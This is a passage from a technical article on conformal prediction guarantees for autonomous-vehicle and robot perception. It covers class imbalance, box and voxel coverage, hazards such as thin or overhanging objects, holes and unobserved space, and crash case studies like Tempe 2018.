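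Driving data are unbalanced enough for average coverage to hide failures on rare classes. In the six BDD100K classes that Timans and colleagues used, 83% of the roughly 850,000 objects are cars. Bicycles, motorcycles and buses together make up 2.6%, so sets with 95% average coverage could miss every one of them. The effect is usually milder. According to *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), average calibration covers common classes more often than the target and rare ones less often. Voxels are often even more unbalanced than objects, since most voxels are free space.

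Class-conditional coverage requires the guarantee to hold for each class y separately:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y) ≥ 1 − α

To achieve coverage for each class separately, Angelopoulos and colleagues split the calibration data by class and calculate a threshold for each. A new object's set then contains every class whose score is within that class's threshold. Developers can choose a different error rate α for each class, such as 1% for pedestrians and 5% for trucks.

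By the rank formula, each class needs at least (1 − α)/α calibration examples of its own for a finite threshold, which is 99 at α = 1% and 999 at α = 0.1%. With only 98 pedestrians in the calibration data and α = 1%, "person" goes into every set. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026), on diagnosing Parkinson's disease, notes that coverage for such a class is 100%, but the label no longer helps distinguish one object from another because every set contains it.

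Ninety-nine examples are also a bare minimum. With 99 to 198 examples and α = 1%, the threshold is the highest score, so one unusual or mislabelled object determines it. Timans and colleagues used 5,000 COCO images, which contain 283 buses, and put half of the images into calibration. The calibration half therefore supplied about 140 buses at most, and the one with the highest score set the threshold for buses.

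As a compromise, *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) pools classes that behave similarly and gives them a shared threshold. On datasets with 100 to 1,000 classes and few examples of each, this often brought coverage of individual classes closer to the target than either a single threshold or fully separate ones. But the guarantee then holds only on average across the pool. If a developer pools 60 wheelchair users with 600 pedestrians, 95% coverage allows 33 misses, and all 33 could be wheelchair users.

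Class-conditional coverage also does not limit how often "person" appears in the sets for objects that are not people. If a detector gives some pedestrians at night a softmax value of only 0.01 for "person", the calibrated sets may have to include "person" for every bin and bollard that reaches the same value. A planner that slows down whenever a set includes "person" would then do so almost everywhere.

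### From class sets to box intervals

Buses and pedestrians need different margins, so Timans and colleagues calibrate their box intervals separately for each class. But on the road, the system has only a predicted class. If the margin is 25 pixels for buses and 10 for cars, a bus that the detector mistakes for a car gets the 10-pixel margin, and the guarantee for buses no longer applies.

Their two-step method passes the uncertainty about the class on to the box:

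1. For each class, calibrate a threshold for the class score at α = 1%.
2. For each class, calibrate thresholds for the four edges, at α = 10% for the whole box.
3. For a new object, form the set of possible classes.
4. For each edge, use the largest threshold of any class in the set.

If the set is {car, bus}, the margin is 25 pixels. Whenever the set contains the true class, the margin is at least as wide as that class requires.

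The researchers tested the method on COCO, BDD100K and Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, with a detector trained on COCO's 80 classes. When they used only the most probable class, they regularly missed the class target, and box coverage also tended to fall short on the larger datasets. Using all 80 classes met both targets but made the box intervals far too wide. The calibrated sets met both targets with an average of four classes or fewer. Their box coverage usually exceeded its target because the largest margin in the set is often wider than necessary for the object.

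When Ries and colleagues repeated the method on KITTI, the boxes were noticeably looser than with the same thresholds for all classes. The average IoU fell by 6.5 percentage points with fixed intervals and by almost 4 with scaled ones. They did not try the method on BDD100K or CODA, where they expected greater class uncertainty to produce large sets and overly wide boxes. The method is therefore likely to loosen boxes most in unfamiliar scenes, where misclassification is also most likely.

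Timans and colleagues state their guarantee for "any known object class", which excludes objects without a class of their own, such as pushchairs in COCO. If the detector draws a box around a pushchair, the softmax values for the known classes still add up to 1, so the set of possible classes might be {bicycle, chair}. The margin then comes from errors on bicycles and chairs, which may be very different from errors on pushchairs. An empty set could serve as a warning that an object fits no class well, but both teams avoid empty sets by inserting the most probable class.

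A known class can also be broader than its name suggests. COCO has no separate class for riders, so the researchers merged the riders in Cityscapes and BDD100K with pedestrians under "person". The 90% box coverage for "person" is therefore an average over pedestrians and cyclists.

### What a class leaves out

With that merged label, the set {person} is correct both for a cyclist moving at 6 metres per second and for a pedestrian standing at the kerb. Two seconds later, the cyclist has travelled 12 metres and the pedestrian may not have moved. Separate classes for riders and pedestrians would fix this case, but an adult waiting to cross and a child chasing a ball would still share the label "pedestrian".

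The class "car" also leaves out some hazards. An opening door can extend about a metre from a parked car, so a vehicle that passes 80 centimetres from the labelled box can hit the door. When a van tows a car on a rope, the classes "van" and "car" are both correct, but a planner that treats the space between the vehicles as an ordinary gap may steer into the rope.

Developers can turn such properties into labels, but each new class needs its own calibration data. If one car in 5,000 is being towed, collecting 99 towed cars, the minimum at α = 1%, takes about 495,000 labelled cars. Some properties also can't be seen in a single image. A door that will open in one second may look the same as one that will stay shut, so annotators would have to check later frames to label it.

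### The Tempe crash

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how much can depend on a class label and how much a label can leave out. The crash is not evidence for or against conformal sets, because the vehicle's driving system did not use them.

On the night of March 18, 2018, an SUV running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to continue along that lane. The system gave objects in the class "other" no goal and treated them as static. Whenever the system reclassified an object, it stopped using that object's earlier positions.

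| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately along the left lane and static |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's path |
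| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

The system detected the woman more than five seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her class, it discarded the earlier positions that could have revealed her sideways movement. Even the correct class might not have been enough, because the system assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians."

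The SUV still had room to stop 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 74 metres from the woman and travelling at about 45 miles per hour. Stopping would have taken about 42 metres within the system's braking limits (7 metres per second squared, building up at 5 metres per second cubed). But the system did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as its designers had intended, to guard against false alarms. The safety operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down, and the SUV hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

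Suppose an annotator had labelled the woman and her bicycle as "bicycle", which is defensible. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the set {bicycle} would have covered the label, but the predicted path ran parallel to the SUV's. The larger set {vehicle, bicycle, other} would have covered the label throughout, yet until the last 1.5 seconds, none of the paths the system assigned to those classes entered the SUV's lane. A planner that allowed for every class in the set could therefore still have driven on.

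After the crash, Uber changed the system so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the object's class changes. The predicted path now depends more on the object's past motion and less on its assigned class.

### When several classes call for the same action

A large class set is harmless if the planner would do the same thing for every class in it. If the set for an object stopped ahead is {car, truck, bus}, the ego vehicle has to brake whichever it is. If the set is {plastic bag, child}, braking is safe for both, but the vehicle may stop unnecessarily for a bag.

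One general rule is to choose the action whose worst outcome over the set is best. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that this rule is optimal, in a worst-case sense, for someone who wants the best result that can be guaranteed with probability 1 − α. The rule does not account for what happens in the remaining cases.

Because of those cases, a set of one class is not always enough, even when the class captures everything relevant. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, minimize the expected loss instead. For an action a, let ℓ_in(a) be its largest loss over the classes in the set and ℓ_out(a) its largest loss over the classes outside it. The worst possible expected loss is then

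L(a) = ℓ_in(a) + α × max(0, ℓ_out(a) − ℓ_in(a))

Suppose the set is {plastic bag} and α = 5%. Driving on has a loss of 0 if the object is a bag and 1,000 if it is a child, while braking has a loss of 10 either way. A planner that considers only the set drives on. By the formula, the worst-case expected loss is 50 for driving on and 10 for braking, so the planner should brake.

The formula assumes that coverage holds for each individual input, but Wang and Dobriban apply it to sets whose coverage holds only on average. They rely on experiments to show that it helps. In a test on chest X-rays, they increased the penalty for the most serious treatment errors tenfold. Their method then almost eliminated those errors, while a method that considered only the diagnoses in the set did not.

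### Sets weighted by cost or grouped by response

Developers can change which classes go into a set instead of how the planner uses it. *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction* (Cortes-Gomez, Patiño et al., 2024) adds a penalty for each listed class to the APS score. The guarantee of average coverage still holds, and in some tests the average penalty fell by 60% to 75%. For one skin cancer patient, the ordinary method listed nine diagnoses, some benign and some malignant. A related method from the same study listed five, all malignant, which gives a doctor a clearer idea of what to do next.

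In driving, a penalty like this could leave pedestrians uncovered. Listing "person" makes the vehicle slow down, so the class would get a high penalty and tend to drop out of the sets. Average coverage could stay at 95% because pedestrians are rare. Class-conditional calibration protects against this. If the penalty for "person" is a fixed amount, it raises the scores of the calibration pedestrians and their threshold equally, so the sets don't change.

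Another approach is to group classes that require the same action. *Enhancing Conformal Prediction via Class Similarity* (Fargion, Dabah and Tirer, 2025) adds a penalty λ to the score of every class outside the group of the most probable class. The penalty raises the threshold by at most λ, so it cannot add a class from another group to a set. Across several image datasets, the sets contained fewer groups and usually fewer classes, with the same average coverage.

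By the same argument, the penalty can reduce coverage only for objects whose true class is outside the predicted group. This is a drawback because the detector's first choice suggests the wrong action for these objects. Suppose 50 of 1,000 objects are uncovered, 20 of them because the detector chose the wrong group. After the penalty, there could still be 50 misses, but with 40 due to a wrong group. Coverage would still be 95%, but the number of dangerous misses would have doubled. Fargion and colleagues measure the number of groups per set, not the rate of these dangerous misses.

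Class hierarchies can also make sets easier to act on. Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity*, build sets from the branches of a class tree, so the output could be "vehicle" instead of an arbitrary list. In a user study for *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025), annotators significantly preferred sets that took the hierarchy into account. This preference does not show that such sets would make driving safer, especially if the tree follows everyday categories. Those categories group parked and oncoming cars together as vehicles, although the two require different responses.

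Conformal risk control, which Andéol and colleagues use for their class lists, lets developers give some errors more weight than others. The loss could be 1 if the list for a pedestrian omits "person" and 0.1 for any other omission. However, if pedestrians make up 2% of objects, an average loss of 1% would still allow half of them to be missed. Limiting misses to 1% of pedestrians requires a target of 0.02%, and hence at least 4,999 calibration objects. About 100 of those would be pedestrians, so weighting requires roughly as much data as class-conditional calibration.

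Developers can use less data by calibrating on responses instead of classes. If pedestrians and cyclists both belong to "give way", 60 examples of each are enough for a finite threshold at α = 1%. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) goes further and uses only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". The guarantee then holds for the group as a whole, and depends on the group's definition including everything that requires the response.

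Wang and Dobriban's driving experiment shows how such a definition can fall short. They reduced each BDD100K image to three yes-or-no labels: whether a person or vehicle is close ahead, whether a vehicle is close on the left, and whether one is close on the right. The available actions were to stop, turn left, turn right or keep going. In the hazardous states, their method chose a colliding action less often than the method that considers only the set, and its average loss was similar or lower.

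They set the penalty for a collision at 60 and the penalty for stopping on a clear road at 6. If the set contains only the all-clear state, the formula gives 60α for driving on and 6 for stopping, so the vehicle drives on whenever α is below 10%. With a more realistic collision penalty of 6,000, it would drive on only if α were below 0.1%.

The labels for the two sides also record only vehicles. Suppose both sides are free of vehicles, a pedestrian is standing close by on the left, and the set leaves open whether the lane ahead is blocked. With the experiment's loss values and α = 1%, turning in either direction has a worst-case expected loss of 5.6, compared with 6 for stopping. The planner therefore turns, and is as likely to turn left as right because the label doesn't include the pedestrian.

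## Definitions of occupied and free space

A planner can often avoid a collision without knowing an object's class. A pushchair that fits none of a detector's classes still takes up space, and a vehicle that stays out of that space will not hit it. Occupancy models therefore describe where something is, although many also predict what it is. Developers still have to define "occupied", and a conformal guarantee depends on that definition.

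### What "covered" means

Voxels and the union of predicted boxes are two ways to describe occupied space. In many voxel models, the state of a cube is either "empty" or a class such as road or person. Other models predict one point per object, usually its centre, and may add a limit on how far the object extends from that point. "Covered" has a different meaning for each:

| Description | What the label contains | What "covered" means |
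|---|---|---|
| Voxels, averaged | A state for every cube | The set for a randomly chosen cube includes its labelled state |
| Union of boxes | A box around each object | No part of a labelled box sticks out of the predicted boxes |
| Centre alone | One point per object | The point lies within a calibrated radius of the prediction |
| Centre plus shape bound | One point per object, with an assumed maximum radius | The whole object lies within an enlarged disc, if the assumed radius is right |

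### Voxel averages and empty space

SemanticKITTI, a widely used driving dataset, labels a volume that extends 51.2 metres ahead of the car, 25.6 metres to each side and 6.4 metres in height. Its voxels are 20 centimetres wide, so each scene has about 2.1 million of them. *α-OCC* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that 92.91% of the dataset's voxels are empty. A system that labels every voxel "empty" therefore meets a 90% guarantee averaged over voxels without detecting any occupied space.

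Correct calibration can produce this result, just as it can leave out a rare class of object. Suppose the calibration set has 100,000 voxels, of which 92,910 are empty. At α = 10%, the threshold is the 90,001st smallest score. If the network is confident about empty voxels and unsure about occupied ones, the scores up to that threshold all belong to empty voxels, and no occupied voxel's prediction set contains "occupied".

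Raising the target to 95%, or even 99.99%, does not guarantee that the sets cover any person voxels. At 95%, the sets must cover about 2,100 of the 7,090 occupied voxels, but these can all be road and vegetation. Person voxels make up only 0.007% of the data, or seven in 100,000, so the sets could miss all of them and still reach 99.99% coverage.

The number of voxels also overstates the effective size of the calibration set. If glare hides a pedestrian, the model gets all of that pedestrian's voxels wrong together, and probably again in the next frame. *Finite-Sample Conformal Coverage Recovery via Fusion under Degraded Local Guarantees* (2026) starts from the problem that such correlations in space and time pull the coverage of a single robot's occupancy map below its target, and proposes combining the maps of several robots.

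### α-OCC and the recall of person voxels

Class-conditional coverage would address the imbalance by setting a separate threshold for person voxels. But Su and colleagues found that ordinary class-conditional calibration tends to give most voxels a non-empty prediction set, including voxels that are actually free space, so a planner would find obstacles almost everywhere.

Their method works in two steps. It decides whether a voxel is occupied, and only then lists possible classes for the occupied ones. For a rare class y, the occupancy step guarantees

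P(voxel marked occupied | label is y) ≥ 1 − α_o

This guarantee applies to occupied recall, the share of the class's voxels that the system marks as occupied, whatever class it then assigns them. If the class step has an error rate of α_s, the two guarantees multiply to (1 − α_o)(1 − α_s), just as the bounds on missed objects and box margins multiply.

The occupancy score compares the softmax values p with a reference that gives the empty state a tiny value ε and every other class the value 1. With p₁ as the value for "empty", it is

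s = p₁ ln(p₁/ε) + Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where the sum runs over the other classes. This equals p₁ ln(1/ε) − H(p), where H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the network spreads its values. The system marks a voxel as occupied if the score is low enough, so either a low value for "empty" or a very uncertain network counts in favour of an obstacle.

Suppose two voxels both have a value of 0.6 for "empty". In one, the remaining 0.4 all goes to "car", while in the other it is split equally among four classes. A score based on the total for non-empty classes would treat them alike. Their entropies are 0.67 and 1.23, so a score based on entropy marks the second voxel as occupied before the first. Su and colleagues chose entropy because networks tend to spread their values across classes for rare objects. In their comparisons, it gave a better overall IoU at the same recall than a score based on the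 class value or on the total for non-empty classes.

The abstract reports a 45% relative improvement in occupied recall for a 3.4% relative reduction in performance. In the experiment on SemanticKITTI, the share of person voxels marked as occupied rose from 20.69% without the method to 30% with it, and the IoU for all occupied space fell from 45.85 to 44.38 out of 100. The 3.4% is relative to an IoU of 45.94, which the method reached at a recall of 21.75%. The improvement is real and the loss in IoU is small, but the system still marked about 70% of person voxels as empty.

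The guarantee allows this because the researchers set the target error rates relative to the original model's errors. In their example, a model that gets 90% of person voxels wrong, with a scaling factor of 0.9, has a target error rate of 81%. The conformal set then has to contain the right class for only 19% of person voxels. A vehicle developer would want a far stricter target, and the percentage of false obstacles would then probably be much higher than 3.4%.

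Some of the missing 70% may be an artefact of the labels. SemanticKITTI merges laser scans taken at different times, so a walking person leaves a trail of "person" voxels in places that are now empty. According to Su and colleagues, nearly all the people and cyclists in the validation data are moving. A model that correctly marks the trail as empty loses recall, so recall does not measure how much of each person's actual body the model found.

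### From voxels to whole people

Even with perfect labels, high voxel recall does not ensure that the system detects each person. Recall is 90% whether the system misses a tenth of every pedestrian's voxels or misses one of ten equally large pedestrians. The area loss for boxes has the same weakness.

A system with lower recall can be safer. Suppose ten pedestrians fill 50 voxels each. If a system marks 15 voxels of each pedestrian as occupied, its recall is 30%, but a planner that avoids every voxel marked occupied has something to avoid at all ten locations. Recall averaged over voxels also weights people by size, so an adult who fills 60 voxels counts as much as three small children who fill 20 each.

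Developers can calibrate on people instead of voxels. For each labelled person, they would keep the lowest occupancy score among that person's voxels and set the threshold from these values. At α = 10%, the system would then mark at least one voxel for 90% of people. If they kept the highest score instead, the system would have to mark the whole body, and it would also mark more empty road as occupied. A compromise is to require only the voxels on the side facing the vehicle.

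*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) has a stricter requirement, because its guarantee holds jointly for every map cell the robot detects, at every time step and along any path. If the prediction set for even one of these cells omits the true label, the whole environment counts as a miss. A map that labels every cell "empty" therefore fails in any environment where the robot detects an obstacle.

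Voxel size also affects the results. In *Monocular 3D Occupancy Perception for Robots on Sidewalks via Hybrid 2D-3D Learning* (2026), enlarging the voxels from 5 to 20 centimetres within the same volume raised the occupancy IoU from 20.24 to 41.18. The paper attributes the increase to coarser grids being easier to predict and less sensitive to noise. The larger voxels also made the robot's map less precise. A doorway 90 centimetres wide may contain only three wholly free 20-centimetre voxels side by side, and in that case a robot 70 centimetres wide could not plan a path through it.

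### Boxes that enclose obstacles from every position

*Perceive with Confidence*, the study by Dixit and colleagues with the four-legged robot and the chairs, avoids the averaging problem by giving each room a single score. Let A be the union of the labelled boxes in a room, and Bₛ the union of the boxes that the detector predicts from robot position s. The score is

U = the smallest q for which A ⊆ Bₛ + Δ_q at every sampled position s

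where Δ_q moves every side of every predicted box outward by q. From each position, A includes only the boxes that the robot can see.

Suppose the detector's output must be inflated by 0.1 metres at 1,999 positions in a room, but by 0.9 metres at one position where a chair back hides the seat. The room's score is the largest of these inflations, 0.9 metres, whereas an average over positions would count only one bad view in 2,000. Closed-loop shift doesn't change the score, because a planner can change how often the robot visits each position but not the largest inflation required across them.

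The score compares unions, so no matching is necessary. If the detector misses a chair but the inflated box of its neighbour encloses it, the chair counts as covered. In an image, this kind of substitution hid the detector's failure to find the child in front of the bus. In three dimensions, it is harmless to a planner that keeps out of occupied space, because the chair is inside the region the planner avoids.

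In a new room, with probability at least 1 − α, the inflated boxes enclose all visible labelled boxes from every sampled position, so the space that the robot classifies as free never contains part of a labelled obstacle. Any safe planner that keeps the robot in that space therefore has a collision rate of at most α. This bound depends on coverage from all positions at once, because the robot intersects successive views of the occupied region, and a single view that omits a chair would permanently remove it from the map. If coverage held only for each view separately, each additional view would be another chance to lose an obstacle.

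Dixit and colleagues calibrated the method on 400 simulated rooms with one to five chairs each, then tested it on a real robot in 30 layouts with four to eight chairs that were not in the calibration data. They compared it with a calibration that also aimed for 85% but averaged errors over positions as well as rooms.

| | Largest error over positions | Average over positions |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation on each side | 0.73 m | 0.02 m |
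| Layouts without a collision | 90% | About half |
| Layouts with a misdetection | Low, according to the study | All |

The simulated tests used slightly different inflations, 0.75 and 0.05 metres. On the real robot, the 90% figure comes from 27 successes in 30 layouts. This is consistent with the 85% guarantee but is weak evidence for it, because a true safety rate of 75% could also produce that result. The difference between the two methods is much clearer, since the averaged version classified part of a chair as free space in every layout.

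An inflation of 0.73 metres turns a chair half a metre wide into an obstacle almost two metres wide. In the narrowest layouts, the gaps between chairs were about 1.8 metres, and inflation left about 0.4 metres of that free. The robot could still reach its goals because successive views shrank the occupied region, and its paths were about as long as those of the other method.

A better detector reduces the inflation, but training it uses up rooms that could have served for calibration. The researchers tested three ways of dividing the 400 rooms:

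| Rooms for training | Rooms for calibration | Inflation | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 0.68 m | 89% |
| 200 | 200 | 0.64 m | 94% |
| 300 | 100 | 0.93 m | 76% |

With only 100 calibration rooms, the method has to calibrate at a stricter level in case those rooms are unrepresentative, and this outweighs the benefit of the extra training. For that training, the researchers replaced the usual IoU objective with one that gives most weight to enclosing the labelled box.

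The guarantee assumes that obstacles do not move. The robot only adds to its free space, so an area it has cleared stays free on the map even if someone later pushes a chair into it. The guarantee also covers only labelled boxes in rooms like those used for calibration. It does not apply to a bag on the floor if the calibration rooms contained only labelled chairs. It also assumes that the detector behaves much the same between the 2,000 sampled positions as it does at the nearest samples.

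Dixit and colleagues also outline a version for voxels, which adjusts the confidence above which a voxel counts as occupied rather than the amount by which boxes are inflated. Each room's score would be the change in that threshold needed for the occupied voxels to contain all obstacles from every position. This would give a voxel model's output a guarantee that covers whole rooms, and labeling every voxel "empty" would no longer satisfy it.

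### An object's centre and its body

Methods for moving obstacles often calibrate the error in one predicted point. In *Safe-Ballbot*, for example, the conformal set is a disc around an obstacle's predicted centre, and the guarantee is that the disc contains the actual centre. Part of the obstacle's body can still lie outside the disc when its centre is inside.

Suppose the calibrated radius is 0.2 metres, the obstacle's radius is 0.6 metres and the robot's radius is 0.4 metres. A planner that allows only for the calibrated radius and the robot's radius keeps the robot's centre 0.6 metres from the obstacle's predicted centre. Even if the prediction is perfect, the robot and the obstacle overlap, because their centres need to be at least 1 metre apart. To allow for the largest covered error as well, the planner needs to keep the robot's centre at least 1.2 metres from the predicted centre.

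Kim, Fradi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Semantic Safety*, add the missing allowance explicitly. Their simulated four-legged robot has to avoid objects that are about to move, such as a loose ceiling fixture or a stack of blocks in the path of a rolling ball. A vision-language model predicts what will happen, and a disc represents the space that each object will occupy. The radius of the disc is the sum of

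- ρ, the calibrated error in the object's position,
- r, a known limit on how far the object extends from its reference point, and
- d, the spread between possible versions of the event, such as different moments at which the fixture could come loose.

If the calibrated position is covered and r is correct, the disc contains the whole object. The planner adds the robot's radius and 5 centimetres of clearance.

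Each calibration run gets one score, which is the largest position error over all objects, observation times and future times after each error is scaled by how hard the position is to predict. The guarantee therefore holds jointly at all those times. *Safe-Ballbot* calibrates each time step separately, so covering 20 steps jointly at α = 5% requires a level of 0.25% per step. A finite threshold then needs at least 399 calibration runs, compared with 19 when each run has a single score.

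A missing or unusable prediction counts as the worst possible error, so a calibration run that contains one gets an infinite score. With 1,000 calibration runs and a 5% error level, the threshold stays finite only if at most 49 runs have infinite scores. In operation, an object with an invalid prediction is treated as occupying the entire plane. The robot may briefly continue on an earlier prediction that is still valid. Otherwise it makes an emergency stop. Kim and colleagues do not claim that stopping is always safe.

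This rule works because the system has a list of objects in advance and can tell when one of them has no prediction. It cannot do this for objects that are not on the list, and Kim and colleagues exclude those objects from their safety claim.

The shape bound is also an assumption. If the fixture trails a cable that extends beyond r, the robot can run into the cable even when the position error is zero, and the collision would not show up in the calibration scores. A single radius also suits long objects poorly. A disc that covers a bus 12 metres long and 2.5 metres wide has a radius of 6.1 metres and an area of about 118 square metres, although the bus itself covers 30. On a road, the disc would block the neighbouring lanes.

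In 150 simulated runs per method, the robot avoided collisions in 99.3% of runs with the full method and 43.3% with a similar controller that used only the objects' current positions. Stopping short of the goal counted as safe. Removing the calibrated error ρ from the full method lowered the rate to 98.7%, a difference of one run, so nearly all of the improvement came from predicting the objects' motion. The experiment gives little evidence about the value of calibration, perhaps because the other allowances were already large enough.

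### Thin objects

A chain across a four-metre driveway passes through about 20 SemanticKITTI-sized voxels. If the model misses all of them, the vehicle hits the chain, but voxel coverage in that scene falls by only 0.001 percentage points.

In 2025, Waymo recalled the software on 1,212 driverless vehicles after repeated collisions of this kind with chains, gates and similar barriers. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), published by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, mentions seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024 and nine more by December 2024, none of which caused an injury. Waymo attributes them to how its system detected or responded to the objects, so some of the barriers may have been on the vehicle's map.

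Poles and wires are hard to detect partly because they return only a weak signal to cameras and radar, which *Aerial Field Robotics* (2024), a review of flying robots, attributes to their small cross-section. *Saranga* (2026) describes a palm-sized drone with ultrasound sensors and a neural network designed to pick out faint echoes. In a test with plastic and aluminium obstacles a few centimetres wide, the drone succeeded in 17 of 21 trials.

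The rules for building an occupancy map can remove thin objects that the sensors did pick up. *OneOcc* (2025) deletes isolated voxels and small connected groups from its labels to remove noise, but a few scattered laser points on a chain can leave the same pattern. The procedure includes a setting meant to preserve thin structures, which helps only if enough neighbouring voxels contain points. *AdaOcc* (2026), an indoor occupancy model, lists objects that fill only a few voxels among its limitations. If the chain is missing from both the labels and the prediction, its voxels count as correctly predicted empty space.

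Combining definitions of occupied space may help. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) concerns a Tesla feature that moves a car through a car park while the user supervises by phone. NHTSA counted 97 crashes in millions of sessions, most often with parking gates, adjacent parked cars and short bollards. After one car drove into a gate arm, Tesla introduced a more detailed occupancy network, and nine months later it added object detections from a separate network. NHTSA closed the investigation because incidents were rare and minor, but did not report how much either change reduced collisions with gates.

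### Overhanging and falling objects

Many planners use a flat map that records whether each patch of ground is occupied. When a parked trailer carries a long load, its wheels occupy the ground, but the ground beneath the overhanging load is unoccupied. A label that marks this ground as free is correct, but a car that drives there because of the label will hit the load.

In Lindon, Utah, in 2016, a Tesla Model S slid under the nose of a parked trailer and its overhanging aluminium tubing, which smashed the windscreen, Heavy Duty Trucking reports. The owner said that the car had started by itself. According to The Drive's *Tesla Responds to Self-Driving Model S Accident Claims*, Tesla replied that its logs showed he had activated Summon, an earlier version of the same feature. In either case, the car did not stop for the load. autoevolution's *Tesla Model S Owner Claims His Car Crashed by Itself*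 points out that Tesla had warned owners that the car might not detect obstacles that were very narrow, low or hanging from a ceiling.

A height limit on the map can also leave out a hazard. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the comparison controllers added an object to the map only when its lowest point was within 0.55 metres of the floor. This is sensible for ceiling lamps that stay in place, but a fixture that falls from 2.5 metres is moving at about 6 metres per second when it reaches the 0.55-metre limit, and it hits the floor less than a tenth of a second later. In one trial, a robot with such a map walked under the fixture and collided with it. When the predicted fall was included as future occupancy, the robot began braking 2.9 seconds before the fixture came off.

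### Holes and water

A voxel model that labels every part of a hole "empty" is correct, because a hole is empty space. The hazard is the missing ground, which a map of obstacles does not represent.

Holes are also difficult to see from a distance. Suppose a sensor is mounted 1.5 metres above the ground, and a hole half a metre wide begins 10 metres ahead. The line of sight over the near edge drops only 7.5 centimetres across the hole, so the sensor sees only that much of the far wall, at the top. The rest of the hole is a gap in the data. *Automatic Navigation Map Generation for Mobile Robots in Urban Environments* (2024) explains that an algorithm looking for jumps in height finds none, because the points on both sides of the gap lie on level ground. The paper's method fills the gap with artificial lower points, which makes the edge detectable. This also creates false obstacles wherever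 measurement noise has left a gap, so the method needs a further step to filter them out.

Simplifications that save computing time can remove evidence of a hazard. *Point cloud obstacle detection with the map filtration* (2024) fits a plane to the floor, then removes the floor from the data. Cutting off everything below a fixed height would be faster, but the paper warns that this could miss a hole in the surface.

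Water can also make unoccupied space impassable. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle reached a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, until it has a final remedy, restricts where and when they drive if flooding is likely. Detection worked, so a wider margin or a lower α would not have helped. The planner needed information about whether the vehicle could cross the water, which a state of "free" or "occupied" does not include.

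### Unobserved space counted as free

Sensors cannot see behind a parked van, so a map needs a rule for labeling the space there. Some rules label it empty by default. For its benchmark, *FreeOcc* (2026) gives each grid cell the label of the nearest observed voxel within one voxel's width, or labels the cell empty if there is none. It then uses the camera positions to work out which cells were observable and excludes the rest from evaluation.

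Excluding unknown cells is reasonable for a benchmark, since nobody knows whether they are occupied. But if developers calibrate on such data, those cells contribute no scores, and the coverage guarantee applies only to observed space. A planner that treats the excluded cells as empty is making an assumption that calibration has not tested.

Mapping software can also mark space as free when it contains an obstacle. Ray tracing, a common technique, marks as free every cell between the sensor and the surface it detects. On a two-dimensional map, a ray that passes above a low obstacle can therefore clear the obstacle's cell. *RTAB-Map as an Open-Source Lidar and Visual SLAM Library* (2024) reports that two-dimensional ray tracing wrongly cleared some obstacles that had not moved. It also reports that one stereo-camera map made without ray tracing contained almost no free cells.

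Dixit and colleagues avoid both errors by keeping "unknown" as a separate state that the robot may not enter. On a road, this rule limits speed. If a van hides everything more than 5 metres ahead in a vehicle's path, and the vehicle can brake at 6 metres per second squared, the vehicle must approach at no more than 7.7 metres per second, ignoring reaction time. Even that speed is safe only if whatever is behind the van stays there, because a pedestrian who steps out enters space that the map has already marked as free.

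## What ground-truth labels leave out

Leaving unobserved cells out of a benchmark is one of many annotation rules. Others specify which objects to box, where a box ends and which areas to skip. Calibration compares predictions only with the finished labels, so all of these rules affect what a conformal set covers. If annotators leave side mirrors out of vehicle boxes, 95% coverage means that the sets contain 95% of the boxes drawn this way.

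A label can follow the labeling rules and still omit something solid, as the truck's box omitted its trailer in the earlier example. Annotators can also make mistakes, such as overlooking a pedestrian. Even competent annotators can disagree, for example over whether a person standing astride a bicycle is a cyclist. These three problems affect coverage differently, and collecting more labels of the same kind does not solve any of them.

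### Published annotation rules

Ma, Hua and Kong (2025) report in *AutoExpert* that, among the established lidar datasets for driving, only nuScenes and PandaSet have released their official annotation guidelines. For the others, developers have to piece the rules together from papers and documentation. *nuScenes Revisited* by Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) gives more details about nuScenes, and Waymo's *Perception* page documents the Waymo Open Dataset.

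Some smaller datasets have more explicit rules. They include *TUMTraf V2X Cooperative Perception Dataset* (2024), *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), the roadside dataset *R-LiViT* (2025) and the tracking benchmark *MOT16* (2016). *Surround-view Fisheye BEV-Perception for Valet Parking* (2022) describes another such dataset, for self-parking cars.

| Part or object | Rule | What can lie outside a covered label |
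|---|---|---|
| Side mirrors | Outside the box (*TUMTraf V2X Cooperative Perception Dataset*) | The mirrors |
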